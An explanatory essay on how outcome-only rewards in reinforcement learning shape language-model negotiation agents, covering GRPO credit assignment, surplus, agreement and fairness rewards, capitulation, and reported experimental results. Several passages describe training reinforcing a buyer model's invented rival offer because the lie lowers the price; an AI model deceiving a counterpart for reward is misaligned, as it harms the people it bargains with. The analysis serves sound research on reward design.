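# What outcome-only rewards for reaching agreement teach a model about bargaining

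## Bargaining, and how a reward at the end reaches every turn

In a negotiation, parties who want something from each other but disagree about the terms try to settle them by talking. Large language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time, can now negotiate by making offers, arguing for them, refusing counter-offers and closing deals. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) describes such agents entering sales, procurement and contract negotiation, where a weak bargainer gives up real money.

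Reinforcement learning is one way to make a model bargain better. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In a negotiation, the settlement is easy to grade because a program can read a price off the last message. It is much harder to grade whether a remark along the way was wise, fair or true, and researchers often leave the talk ungraded. The model still learns to talk, and what it learns depends on how training applies the final grade to the individual remarks.

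### A seller at $60, a buyer at $100

Suppose a seller's cost for an item is $60 and a buyer can pay at most $100. Each of these limits is a *reservation price*, the worst price a party can accept without being worse off than with no deal. The prices from $60 to $100 make up the *bargaining range*. A sale anywhere in the range creates $40 of gain, and the price determines only how the two parties divide it. At $70 the buyer gains $30 and the seller $10, so the buyer's *surplus share* (the fraction of the range that one party captures) is 75% and the seller's is 25%. At $80 they split the gain evenly. If they don't reach a deal, they lose the whole $40.

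Neither side knows the other's limit. A buyer who hears an asking price of $95 cannot tell whether the seller's cost is $60 or $90. There may also be no range of prices that both can accept. If the buyer's limit had been $50, any price would have left at least one side worse off, and the sensible choice would have been to walk away. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) trains models on both situations, with a range in about 65% of the scenarios. The *deal rate*, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, is therefore a poor measure of skill on its own, because a good bargainer often reaches a deal when a range exists but never when there is none.

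### One dialogue, one number

A training episode is one complete negotiation. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to play a buyer with a private budget, while a second model, which the training leaves unchanged, plays the seller. At each turn the buyer model writes some private reasoning, a message, and a formal action such as an offer or an acceptance. The program removes the reasoning and passes the rest to the seller. The negotiation ends when either side accepts or quits, or after six exchanges, and the buyer model then receives a single numerical reward.

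For a deal within budget, that number is the buyer's surplus share. In the running example, a purchase at $70 scores 0.75 and a purchase at $100 scores 0. The program can calculate this because it has both limits, although the buyer model sees only its own. An offer above budget or a badly formatted message ends the episode with a reward of −1. Ending without agreement gives a reward of 0.

The *no-deal payoff* is the reward for ending without agreement. Researchers choose it, and it need not match what walking away would be worth to a real buyer or seller. Tabacof and Joglekar train a seller to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. The seller's reward for a deal ranges from 0 for its worst feasible contract to 1 for its best, less small deductions for malformed turns and for prolonging the talks. Its reward for no deal is −0.3, so it does better by accepting its worst feasible contract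 than by leaving. Liu and colleagues' buyer, by contrast, gets the same reward for a purchase at its limit as for no purchase.

Both are examples of an *outcome-only reward*, a single score given when the negotiation ends. Designs differ in what they reward, and that choice matters a good deal, but they all apply one score to the whole conversation.

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how a reward at the end can affect earlier turns. Two copies of a model take opposed positions on a dilemma, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator, and talk for up to seven turns. If they agree, the copy in training writes up the resolution and another model scores the write-up from 0 to 5. If they don't agree, the reward is 0. The training update applies the reward to the dialogue rather than the write-up, even though no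 sentence in the dialogue is scored individually.

### From the number to the turns

Working out which of many actions deserves the praise or blame for a late result is the *credit assignment problem*. All four of these negotiation studies handle it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning. GRPO runs several attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. Each attempt gets an *advantage*:

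advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the buyer model negotiates the $60/$100 case four times, and its reward is its share of the surplus, or 0 if there is no deal. One negotiation ends without a deal and the others end at $90, $80 and $70, so the rewards are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Their mean is 0.375 and their standard deviation is about 0.28.

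| How the dialogue ends | Reward | Advantage of every turn in it |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | −1.34 |
| Deal at $90 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| Deal at $80 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| Deal at $70 | 0.75 | +1.34 |

The update raises the probability of what the model wrote in dialogues with a positive advantage and lowers it in dialogues with a negative one, in proportion to the figure in the last column. A clipping rule removes the incentive for a large change at once. Tabacof and Joglekar mask the counterpart's words out of the calculation, so the update acts only on the trained side's words. Real groups usually have more than four dialogues. Liu and colleagues run eight for each of 64 products, or 512 negotiations, before each update.

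Rewards are compared within the group, so the update discourages the $90 deal, even though it leaves the buyer $10 better off, because the group did better on average. Had the other three dialogues failed, the same deal would have received an advantage of +1.73. If all four had ended at $70, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The no-deal payoff also affects the advantages of dialogues that ended in a deal. Setting it at −0.3 instead of 0 moves the advantage of the $90 deal from −0.45 to −0.13, so the update discourages deals like that one much less.

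*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the reward is only success or failure, the weight each attempt gets in training depends on how common success is. If nine attempts in ten succeed, each success gets a weight of about +0.33 and each failure −3, so a failure counts nine times as much as a success.

Suppose that in the $70 dialogue the buyer model complimented the seller's taste, which changed nothing, then falsely claimed that another shop had the item for $65, which brought the seller down, and then made the closing offer. The compliment, the false claim and the closing offer all receive +1.34. In the dialogue that broke down, a sensible question about delivery receives −1.34, the same as the blunder that ended the talks. *TRACE* (2026) describes the same limit in models that use software tools: the advantage can rank a successful attempt above failed ones but cannot separate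 useful moves from redundant or harmful ones within it. The problem grows with the length of the attempt. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) notes that one wrong step early on gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

A single dialogue rewards compliments and lies alike, but training over many dialogues does not. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explains why for the family of methods to which GRPO belongs. The basic estimate of how to change the model is right on average but noisy, because the effect of each action is mixed with the effects of everything before and after it. A compliment that does nothing appears in both good and bad dialogues, so the updates it receives cancel out. But a false claim that regularly lowers the price appears more often in the good ones, so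 its updates add up. More data therefore removes the noise but still reinforces the false claim, because the claim works.

The cancelling takes many dialogues, and a training run includes a limited number. Tabacof and Joglekar's longer runs cover about 13,000. Two versions of their largest seller, trained at different learning rates (the size of each update), ended with scores too close to tell apart, yet one began 30.3% of its turns with the same three words and the other 14.4%. They trained each version once and did not trace the habit to its cause, so this is only a hint. It does show that two models can earn similar rewards with noticeably different phrasing.

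### What a critic changes

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), can divide credit more finely. It trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the final reward from the conversation so far. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the simplest estimate of a turn's advantage is the change in that prediction from before the turn to after the reply.

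Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.40 for the buyer at the start. The prediction is still 0.40 after the compliment and the seller's answer, so the compliment gets 0 and no longer shares credit for the deal. After the false claim, the seller wavers and the prediction rises to 0.60, so the claim gets +0.20. The deal closes at $70 for a reward of 0.75, and the last turn gets the remaining +0.15.

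Much of this precision depends on the settings. Wang and colleagues note that when the reward comes only at the end, the standard choice is to score each turn by the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. The compliment and the false claim then both get +0.35, because the critic's prediction was 0.40 before each, and separating them again requires averaging over many dialogues.

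The critic also has to be accurate, but researchers who tested critics in mathematical reasoning found that they often are not. *VinePPO* (2024) compares critics' predictions with the average result of 256 sampled continuations from the same point, and finds that the errors grow as the reasoning goes on. Wang and colleagues plot predictions for right and wrong solutions and find that the predictions differ clearly only near the end. *DeepSeekMath* gives a related reason for dropping the critic: when only the last token (a word or part of one) is scored, it is hard to train a network to predict accurately at every token. The extra network also uses memory and computation.

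It is unsettled how much it helps to assign credit to individual turns or tokens. On a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle, Li and colleagues found that GRPO training collapsed abruptly and that PPO was more stable. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success rates on four such benchmarks from giving separate credit to whole turns and to the tokens within them. In contrast, *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) reports that, in tool-using agents, spreading the final signal evenly over the turns worked better than using rules of thumb to concentrate it on a few. None of these comparisons involves bargaining.

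This dispute matters less for conduct than one might expect. The critic learns from the same final rewards as everything else, so it values a turn only by the result it predicts, and a perfect critic would reinforce effective deceit more efficiently than GRPO does. The false claim about the other shop gets its +0.20 because it moved the price. If the buyer had truthfully said "I can go up to $100", the prediction might have dropped from 0.40 to 0.10, and that sentence would have received −0.30.

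Rewarding honesty for its own sake requires information that the settlement does not contain. *Process supervision* rewards or corrects the steps of a negotiation, either alongside its result or instead of it. A person, a rule or another model must then decide which steps are good. Tabacof and Joglekar avoid scoring single turns because that would require a judge or a rule about concessions, and either would build in the strategy that the model is supposed to find on its own.

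Without such scores, conduct affects training only through its effect on the final reward. The buyer in the example could hold out for $65, invent a rival offer, flatter the seller, agree to "something around $80" and leave the details open, give in at $95 to be sure of a deal, or argue honestly for an even split. Any of these can end in agreement. Which one earns the highest reward depends on what the reward counts, the no-deal payoff, how the program records the settlement, and who the other party is.

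## Four things a settlement can be rewarded for

A reward given at the end of a negotiation can depend on whether the two sides reach a deal, what the trained side gets from it, how well the two sides do together, or what someone thinks of the result. These four rewards can favor opposite offers from the same buyer to the same seller, though they are easily lumped together as "rewarding agreement".

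An *agreement-only reward* gives the same score to any deal and a lower score to no deal. In the running example, a buyer model would score 1 for a purchase at $65 and 1 for a purchase at $99. None of the experiments below uses such a reward alone, but some designs include one. *EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to choose which emotion to show in debt negotiations and scheduling disputes. The score for a whole dialogue depends on how far each side moved, plus 2 for an agreement or minus 2 for a breakdown.

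An *own-surplus reward* grows with what the trained side gains from the deal. Liu and colleagues' buyer, Tabacof and Joglekar's seller, and the bargainers in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) all learn from one. Designs differ in what they count as a full gain. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's reward is the fraction it captures of the gap between its cost and its list price, so a sale at list price already earns the maximum.

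*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a calendar task that shows how an own-surplus reward differs from an agreement-only one. A model books a meeting for its user with someone who prefers other hours. Any slot free on both calendars completes the task, but the reward ranges from 0 for the slot the other person likes best to 1 for the slot the user likes best.

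A reward can also depend on both sides' results. *Joint value* is the sum of the two gains, while a fairness reward rises as the split gets closer to a chosen standard of fairness, here an equal split. A deal can maximize joint value yet score poorly on fairness if nearly all of the gain goes to one party.

The last kind of reward is a rating, such as the score a judge gives a written resolution in Anantaprayoon and colleagues' work. In *Sotopia-RL* (2025), a language model reads a social exchange and scores how fully one speaker achieved a private goal. The rater can also be the other party in the negotiation, which gives the trained model a reason to please them.

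### The best demand under each reward

Suppose the buyer model makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share *d* of the bargaining range. The seller accepts with probability 1 − *d*, so it always accepts a demand for nothing, accepts a demand for half the range half the time, and never accepts a demand for all of it. The expected reward is the probability of a deal times the reward for that deal, plus the probability of no deal times the reward for no deal.

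If the reward is 1 for reaching any deal and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is 1 − *d*. It is highest at *d* = 0, where the buyer offers its full $100, always gets the item and gains nothing from it. An own-surplus reward gives *d*(1 − *d*), which peaks at *d* = 1/2, an offer of $80. That buyer misses half its deals, each of which would have left both sides better off.

A researcher who dislikes so many failures can penalise them. With Tabacof and Joglekar's payoff of −0.3 for no deal, the expected reward becomes

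*d*(1 − *d*) − 0.3*d* = 0.7*d* − *d*²

and the best demand falls to 0.35, an offer of $86. The deal rate rises from 50% to 65%, while the buyer's average gain slips from 0.25 of the range to about 0.23. This is the direction of the pull and not a forecast for real negotiations. Tabacof and Joglekar's seller bargains over many terms for up to 12 rounds, and their largest model, trained with this penalty, still closed deals worth about 0.62 on a scale from its worst contract to its best.

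A bonus for closing works the same way. If a deal pays *d* + *b* and no deal pays 0, the expected reward is (*d* + *b*)(1 − *d*), and the best demand is (1 − *b*)/2. A bonus of 0.3 gives 0.35 again, because the best demand depends on the gap in reward between no deal and the worst deal. Under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward, the bonus and the penalty produce identical advantages. At *b* = 1 the best demand is zero, so the buyer gives up the whole range even though its reward still increases with every dollar it saves.

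Long and colleagues' reward differs by four points between agreement and breakdown, which is well past that mark. Their score for movement differs by about two points at most between the best and worst deals, so against this seller the closing bonus would outweigh the quality of the deal. As a safeguard, though, the part of their training that shapes the wording uses a judge's score for each turn, and the judge marks down capitulation and vagueness.

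The shape of the reward curve also matters. For games with several items, Hua and colleagues compute a reference deal that is both efficient and fair, and make the reward rise fastest around it. This is still an own-surplus reward, because the score keeps rising past the reference. With the reference at one half, their curve raises the best single demand from 0.50 to about 0.57, because a weak deal now earns less than a proportional reward.

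A simple equal-split reward is 1 for a deal at the midpoint and falls linearly to 0 at either end of the range. Against this seller, the best demand under this reward is also 1/2. A purely selfish buyer and a purely fair one would both offer $80, so nobody could tell them apart by their offers.

### A softer counterpart

Now suppose the seller accepts any demand up to 0.8 and refuses anything higher. The own-surplus buyer should demand exactly 0.8 and pay $68. The equal-split buyer should still offer $80. Under the agreement-only reward, every demand from 0 to 0.8 earns the same, so paying $68 is no better than paying $100.

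| Reward | Best demand if the seller accepts with probability 1 − *d* | Best demand if the seller accepts anything up to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Any agreement | 0 | Any, up to 0.8 |
| Own surplus | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Own surplus, −0.3 for no deal | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Own surplus plus a closing bonus of 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Equal split | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The closing bonus that led the buyer to concede everything to the first seller does not change the buyer's best demand against the second. Such a bonus makes concessions worthwhile only where they raise the chance of a deal, and the second seller accepts without them. The same reward can therefore train a model to give in to one counterpart and bargain hard with another. An even split is also weak evidence that a model has learned to be fair, unless the model still offers one to a counterpart who would have accepted much less.

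### When every dialogue ends in a deal

Training may never reach the best demands. Suppose four dialogues with the soft seller end at $95, $85, $75 and $70. Under an own-surplus reward they score 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.75, so the update favours the two cheaper purchases. Under an agreement-only reward all four score 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the $25 spread in price.

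Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, call this reward saturation and study it in mathematics problems that a model already solves every time. It is also common in longer tasks. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trains agents in a simulated household, about 40% of the attempts in each update had an advantage of zero. Those attempts also weaken the effect of the others, because the update averages over every attempt.

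This happens more often as a model gets better at closing. With eight independent dialogues in a group and a deal rate of 90%, all eight end in a deal 43% of the time. At a deal rate of 99%, the figure is 92%. The pressure that an agreement-only reward puts on a model to give in therefore weakens as breakdowns become rare, and disappears if they stop. A model that almost always closes will mostly go on accepting whatever terms it was already inclined to accept.

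Groups with a single breakdown do carry a signal, but it only separates deals from breakdowns. In a group of seven deals and one breakdown, the breakdown gets an advantage of −2.65 and each deal gets +0.38, which is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows. A purchase at $61 gets the same +0.38 as one at $100.

The usual remedies don't change this. *DSPO* (2025), which trains models to search for information, keeps only groups that mix successes and failures. Under an agreement-only reward, that would mean training only on groups with both deals and breakdowns. Yang and colleagues ask the model for deliberately wrong solutions and put two of them in each group of eight. Average scores over eight benchmarks rose from 28.9 with ordinary GRPO to 31.5 for their smaller model, and from 38.7 to 41.2 for the larger. The equivalent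 in bargaining would be staged breakdowns, which would restore a training signal about reaching agreement but not about price. Yang and colleagues also tried adding a second score, such as a rating of the reasoning, with smaller or less consistent gains. In a negotiation, a second score would turn the agreement-only reward into one of the other kinds of reward.

A reward for agreement alone doesn't teach a model to make good deals, which current models find harder than reaching agreement. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buying and selling tasks and found that they agreed easily but seldom on good terms. A Claude model struck deals close to the largest possible joint value in 21.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. Only about 8% of each model's deals were both efficient and fairly split.

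### Joint value needs something to trade

If only the price is at stake, rewarding a model for joint value is the same as rewarding it for reaching any deal. A buyer who gets *d* leaves the seller 1 − *d*, so the sum is always 1. Hua and colleagues' rewards for buyer and seller add up to 1 at every price in the range, so a model rewarded with the sum would have no reason to prefer one price to another. The best demand is again 0 against the first seller and anything up to 0.8 against the second, and the training signal disappears once every dialogue ends in a deal.

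Even partial concern for the other side can greatly lower a buyer's best demand. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) defines a reward equal to one's own gain plus λ times the counterpart's. In bargaining over a price, this reward equals λ + (1 − λ)*d*, and the best demand against the first seller is (1 − 2λ)/(2 − 2λ), or zero where that is negative. The best demand is 1/2 for a selfish buyer (λ = 0), 1/3 at λ = 1/4, and zero at λ = 1/2. A buyer who wants to beat the seller (λ = −1) demands 3/4. A positive weight on the counterpart's gain therefore acts much like a bonus for closing.

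When the parties value things differently, though, some deals are better for both. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had pairs of small neural networks divide a pool of fruit and vegetables. Each network had its own hidden values for the items and was rewarded either for its own gain or for the pair's joint gain. When the networks could exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols, pairs trained on their own gain captured 75% of the largest possible joint value, and pairs trained on joint gain captured 99%. The joint-gain pairs still captured 95% with no communication at all. The joint-gain reward puts no limit on how unequal the division may be, and Cao and colleagues had expected that a crude rule, such as one side taking everything it values, might do well under it.

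Liao and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5 and a game about sharing books, hats and balls. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that scored above average. This method is simpler than GRPO but also uses only the final score. The deal rate rose from 6.8% to 96.4% with the selfish reward and to 91.0% with the joint one. Under the selfish reward, 46.0% of games ended in a deal that could not be improved for one side without hurting the other, compared with 89.6% under the joint reward. Dialogues grew shorter under the selfish reward and longer under the joint reward, where the copies often told each other exactly what each item was worth to them.

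The selfish copies averaged 5.8 points each, only slightly less than the cooperative ones, which averaged about 6. Liao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to closing more deals, following the rules and no longer inventing items, and little to better strategy. The strictly competitive version did not improve at all against an outside model.

A model trained to look after both sides is vulnerable to a selfish one. Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained agents to agree on which of six clauses to put in a contract. Selfish agents earned their own points for any deal, while prosocial agents earned theirs only if the deal was efficient and gave both sides a positive score. Both kinds lost half a point when talks failed. Two prosocial agents scored 0.65 and 0.66 against each other. When a prosocial agent met a selfish one, the prosocial agent scored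 0.55 and the selfish agent 0.73.

### Three rewards for a Craigslist haggler

The classic comparison in natural language comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. They collected 6,682 dialogues in which people haggled over items listed on Craigslist. They first trained small networks to copy the dialogues, which is called *imitation training* or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then ran reinforcement learning for 5,000 dialogues against a fixed partner that had also learned by imitation.

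Only the reward changed from run to run. The utility reward was 1 at the bot's own target price, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the other side's target. The fairness reward penalised the gap between the two sides' utilities. The length reward counted messages. Failing to reach a deal scored −1 under every reward. For the utility reward, this penalty is no harsher than a payoff of 0 on the surplus-share scale, because the worst deal in the range also scores −1.

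He et al. built each bot in two versions. One wrote its messages word by word, while the other chose a move, such as proposing $150, and then fetched a suitable sentence from the human dialogues. They paid people to bargain with the bots and rate from 1 to 5 how human each one seemed.

| Training | Version | Deal rate | Bot's utility | Gap between the sides | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
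| Imitation only | Words | 75% | −0.32 | 0.64 | 3.0 |
| Imitation only | Moves | 84% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 3.3 |
| Utility | Words | 31% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.7 |
| Utility | Moves | 22% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.8 |
| Fairness | Words | 75% | −0.62 | 1.24 | 1.8 |
| Fairness | Moves | 68% | −0.28 | 0.56 | 3.0 |
| Length | Words | 85% | −0.79 | 1.58 | 1.9 |
| Length | Moves | 40% | 0.89 | 1.78 | 3.0 |

The bots that wrote word by word came to repeat a few sentences. The utility bot's three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of its messages, and the other two bots wrote nothing but their top three. The utility bot nearly always opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. The length bot repeated stock phrases until the other side submitted a price. The bots that chose among moves largely avoided this repetition. Their length bot prolonged the conversation by asking questions, which made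 up 42.4% of its messages when it was buying, against 30.2% for the other bots.

Collapse on this scale is less likely now, because today's language models start from far better language and designs such as Tabacof and Joglekar's penalise drift away from it, but it has not disappeared. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained one small seller at ten times their usual learning rate, it leaked fragments of its machine-readable offers into 91.6% of its messages.

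In bargaining, both utility bots got their full target price whenever they reached a deal, but people usually walked away. With each failure scored as −1, the version that chose moves averaged −0.56 with people, while the imitation bot it was trained from averaged −0.11. Training on the reward had made the bot worse at earning it with people. He and colleagues attribute this to the bot's practice partner, which tended to agree after a few rounds of insistence, whereas people became annoyed.

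Fairness training failed in a similar way. With people, both fairness bots ended with wider score gaps than the imitation bots, and both scored lower than their human partners. By contrast, in the game with books, hats and balls, the word-by-word fairness bot made reasonable offers that people accepted at once, and the two sides finished 0.2 points apart.

On price, the length reward is the closest to an agreement-only reward, because it requires a deal but does not depend on the deal's terms. Of the two bots trained with it, one took about 10% of the range and the other about 95%. A reward that leaves the price open would be expected to produce such a spread, but two bots built differently and trained once each are not enough to prove it.

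### A language model as the judge

A fixed formula is better at scoring prices than manners. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) replaced the formula with GPT-3's judgment. They gave GPT-3 a description of the game, three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation, and the dialogue to be judged. The agent being trained received a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". It had first learned to imitate people, and then practised against a fixed partner in the same game of books, hats and balls.

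They trained agents in four styles. A versatile agent never makes the same proposal twice, and a stubborn one keeps repeating its proposal. A push-over ends with fewer points than its partner, and a competitive agent ends with more. The researchers gave GPT-3 only the examples, not these definitions, which they used to check its judgments.

| Style | Average points ahead of the partner | Share of the agent's messages that were unique | Deal rate |
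|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | +0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | +2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | +1.36 | 52% | 82% |

Changing the examples moved the result by almost six points, with the game, partner and training method held constant. The push-over and the competitive agent had nearly opposite results in points, but only the competitive agent lost deals because of its style. A yes-or-no verdict also affects how hard an agent should push. Suppose the agent is bargaining over a single price with the seller who accepts with probability 1 − *d*, and gets a "yes" for ending up with more than the other side. Its best demand is then just over one half, because a wider margin earns nothing extra and risks the deal.

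The verdicts were fairly reliable. GPT-3's verdicts matched the hidden definitions about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a small classifier trained on the same three examples. Agents trained on GPT-3's verdicts fitted their definition 80% of the time, close to the 84% achieved by agents trained on the definition itself. GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on how people explained their labels. For the stubborn style, it fell from 97% to 79% on average when Kwon and colleagues changed or removed the explanations.

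Because the judge reads the whole dialogue, one score at the end can reward conduct that the settlement does not show, such as never repeating a proposal. However, Kwon and colleagues' agents exchanged only formal moves such as "propose" and "insist". They could not write sentences that flattered or lied, so the experiment does not show whether a judge would detect flattery or lies.

In a pilot, ten people each chose a style for an agent and labelled their own examples. Four wanted an agent that was polite, considerate, compromising or a push-over, four wanted one that was stubborn, competitive or ambitious, and two wanted a versatile one. Participants rated the agents trained on their labels 3.72 out of 5 for how well they fit the chosen style, against 1.56 for agents trained on the reversed labels.

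## Capitulation: when closing the deal displaces its terms

In the running example, a buyer who pays $90 got a good price if the seller would have walked away at $89, but gave up $20 for nothing if the seller would have taken $70. *Capitulation* means giving up value that a party could have kept, or accepting a deal worse than no deal, in order to close. A rational concession also gives up value, but in exchange for something worth more, usually a better chance of a deal.

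An own-surplus buyer does best by offering $80 to the earlier seller who accepts with probability 1 − *d*. Raising the offer from $70 to $80 is a rational concession because it cuts the possible gain from $30 to $20 but doubles the chance of a deal, so the average gain rises from $7.50 to $10. Raising it again to $90 is capitulation because it makes a deal more likely but lowers the average gain to $7.50.

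### A freight broker and a house seller

Freight brokers, who hire trucking companies to carry other firms' loads, sometimes have good reason to concede fast. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, give the broker a formula for its offers. The broker opens at a floor rate and moves towards a target rate as the rounds pass:

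share of the gap conceded = *t*^(*s*/3)

Here *t* is the fraction of rounds completed, and *s* is the gap between floor and target as a percentage of the floor. Suppose the floor is $2,000 and the target is $2,020, a gap of 1%. Halfway through, the broker has conceded 79% of the gap, or about $16. If the target is $2,300, a gap of 15%, the broker has conceded only 3% by then, or about $9.

Holding out over $20 could save very little and might leave the load without a truck, but holding out over $300 is worth that risk. The broker also walks away from any rate above its maximum. Whether a fast concession is capitulation therefore depends on what the broker stands to lose by waiting and on whether it still refuses a bad deal.

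A simulated house sale shows the opposite case. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had two copies of a model bargain over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000, which left the seller about $5,000 above the minimum. Across 100 negotiations per model, the median price was $225,000 for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from OpenAI. At that price the seller gains nothing. Sellers running GPT-4.1-mini often revealed their limit early, against their instructions.

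A single transcript can prove capitulation only when a party accepts a price beyond its own limit. Otherwise, proving it requires knowing what the counterpart would have accepted or comparing results over many negotiations. The comparison must include both the deal rate and the surplus share, because a bargainer can raise either one by giving up some of the other.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a negotiation test for language models, multiplies an agent's deal rate by the average share of the bargaining range it captures when it reaches a deal. The product is the agent's average share across all negotiations, with failures counted as zero. By this measure, a concession is worthwhile only if it raises the product. The test counts deals separately in cases where no price suits both sides.

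### Imitation first, then reward

Bergemann and colleagues measured both figures before and after each stage of training. They trained the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The models bargained for up to ten rounds over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon. They made, accepted and refused offers through formal commands, so mentioning a price in conversation did not commit either side to it.

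The researchers first had DeepSeek-R1, a larger model built for reasoning, negotiate against itself, and trained the Qwen models to copy its turns. They then trained the Qwen models with GRPO, running eight dialogues per scenario against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each Qwen model played the buyer in some dialogues and the seller in others. The reward had four parts.

| Part | What earns it | Maximum |
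|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Messages that contain a readable command | 0.5 |
| Execution | Commands that run without error | 0.5 |
| Consistency | Never accepting a deal worse than one refused earlier, and never offering the counterpart worse terms than it has already rejected | 0.5 |
| Utility | Surplus share if there is a deal; 0 for no deal or a deal at a loss | 1.0 |

The utility part rewards the model for its own surplus. Up to 1.5 of the possible 2.5 points come from parts that do not depend on the price, and one of these, the consistency check, rewards conduct directly. No part gives a bonus just for reaching agreement.

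The evaluation tested each size of model at three stages: before any negotiation training, after imitation, and after reinforcement learning (RL). Each version bargained as buyer and as seller against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, an OpenAI model that it had not faced in training. Every pairing covered 400 scenarios with a bargaining range and 400 without one, for a total of 19,200 negotiations.

Imitation taught the models to hold out. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B buyer's surplus share rose from 22.4% to 40.8% after imitation, then fell to 20.4% after RL. The 14B seller became so demanding after imitation that its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. RL raised its deal rate to 99.0%, but its surplus share dropped from 58.0% to 40.2%.

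The table gives the results for scenarios with a range. Each cell lists the values for the starting model, after imitation, and after RL, in that order. The last column is deal rate multiplied by surplus share.

| Model and role | Counterpart | Deal rate (%) | Surplus share (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 70.0 → 86.3 → 69.8 | 22.4 → 40.8 → 20.4 | 15.7 → 35.2 → 14.2 |
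| 8B buyer | o3-mini | 66.8 → 79.3 → 69.5 | 11.2 → 36.1 → 11.6 | 7.4 → 28.6 → 8.1 |
| 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 80.0 → 70.3 → 78.3 | 32.5 → 60.6 → 31.7 | 26.0 → 42.5 → 24.8 |
| 8B seller | o3-mini | 70.3 → 56.5 → 68.5 | 24.8 → 64.8 → 26.1 | 17.4 → 36.6 → 17.9 |
| 14B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 97.3 → 71.8 → 95.5 | 23.3 → 44.8 → 22.0 | 22.7 → 32.1 → 21.0 |
| 14B buyer | o3-mini | 95.3 → 64.3 → 93.5 | 13.0 → 36.8 → 13.0 | 12.3 → 23.7 → 12.2 |
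| 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 97.3 → 49.3 → 99.0 | 39.4 → 58.0 → 40.2 | 38.3 → 28.6 → 39.8 |
| 14B seller | o3-mini | 94.5 → 41.0 → 95.5 | 33.2 → 61.0 → 37.8 | 31.4 → 25.0 → 36.1 |

The 8B buyer is an exception to the pattern, because imitation raised its deal rate as well as its share. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this model started out so weak that it mainly learned to negotiate coherently.

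The models gave away the largest share of the bargaining range when that range was narrow. In the fifth of scenarios with the lowest buyer limits, the 8B buyer captured 1.8% of the range against o3-mini before training. This rose to 31.5% after imitation training, then fell to 6.9% after RL. In the fifth with the highest limits, the buyer captured 28.3% after RL, because a wide range leaves some gain even for a poor bargainer.

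In scenarios without a range, the 8B seller sometimes sold at a loss. Against o3-mini, it did so in 16 of 400 negotiations (4.00%) at the start, 1 (0.25%) after imitation and 26 (6.50%) after RL. The jump from 1 to 26 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 16 and 26 could be. Against GPT-4.1, the rates were 4.00%, 0.50% and 4.00%. RL therefore undid the improvement from imitation, but it is less certain that RL made the seller worse than it was at the start.

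### Does the reward explain the concessions?

Bergemann and colleagues trace the result to the utility part of the reward. A deal can earn something, but walking away always earns zero. In their view, RL therefore teaches the model to "close the deal", while imitation teaches it to "hold out for good terms". A deal at a loss also earns zero, so the reward does not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

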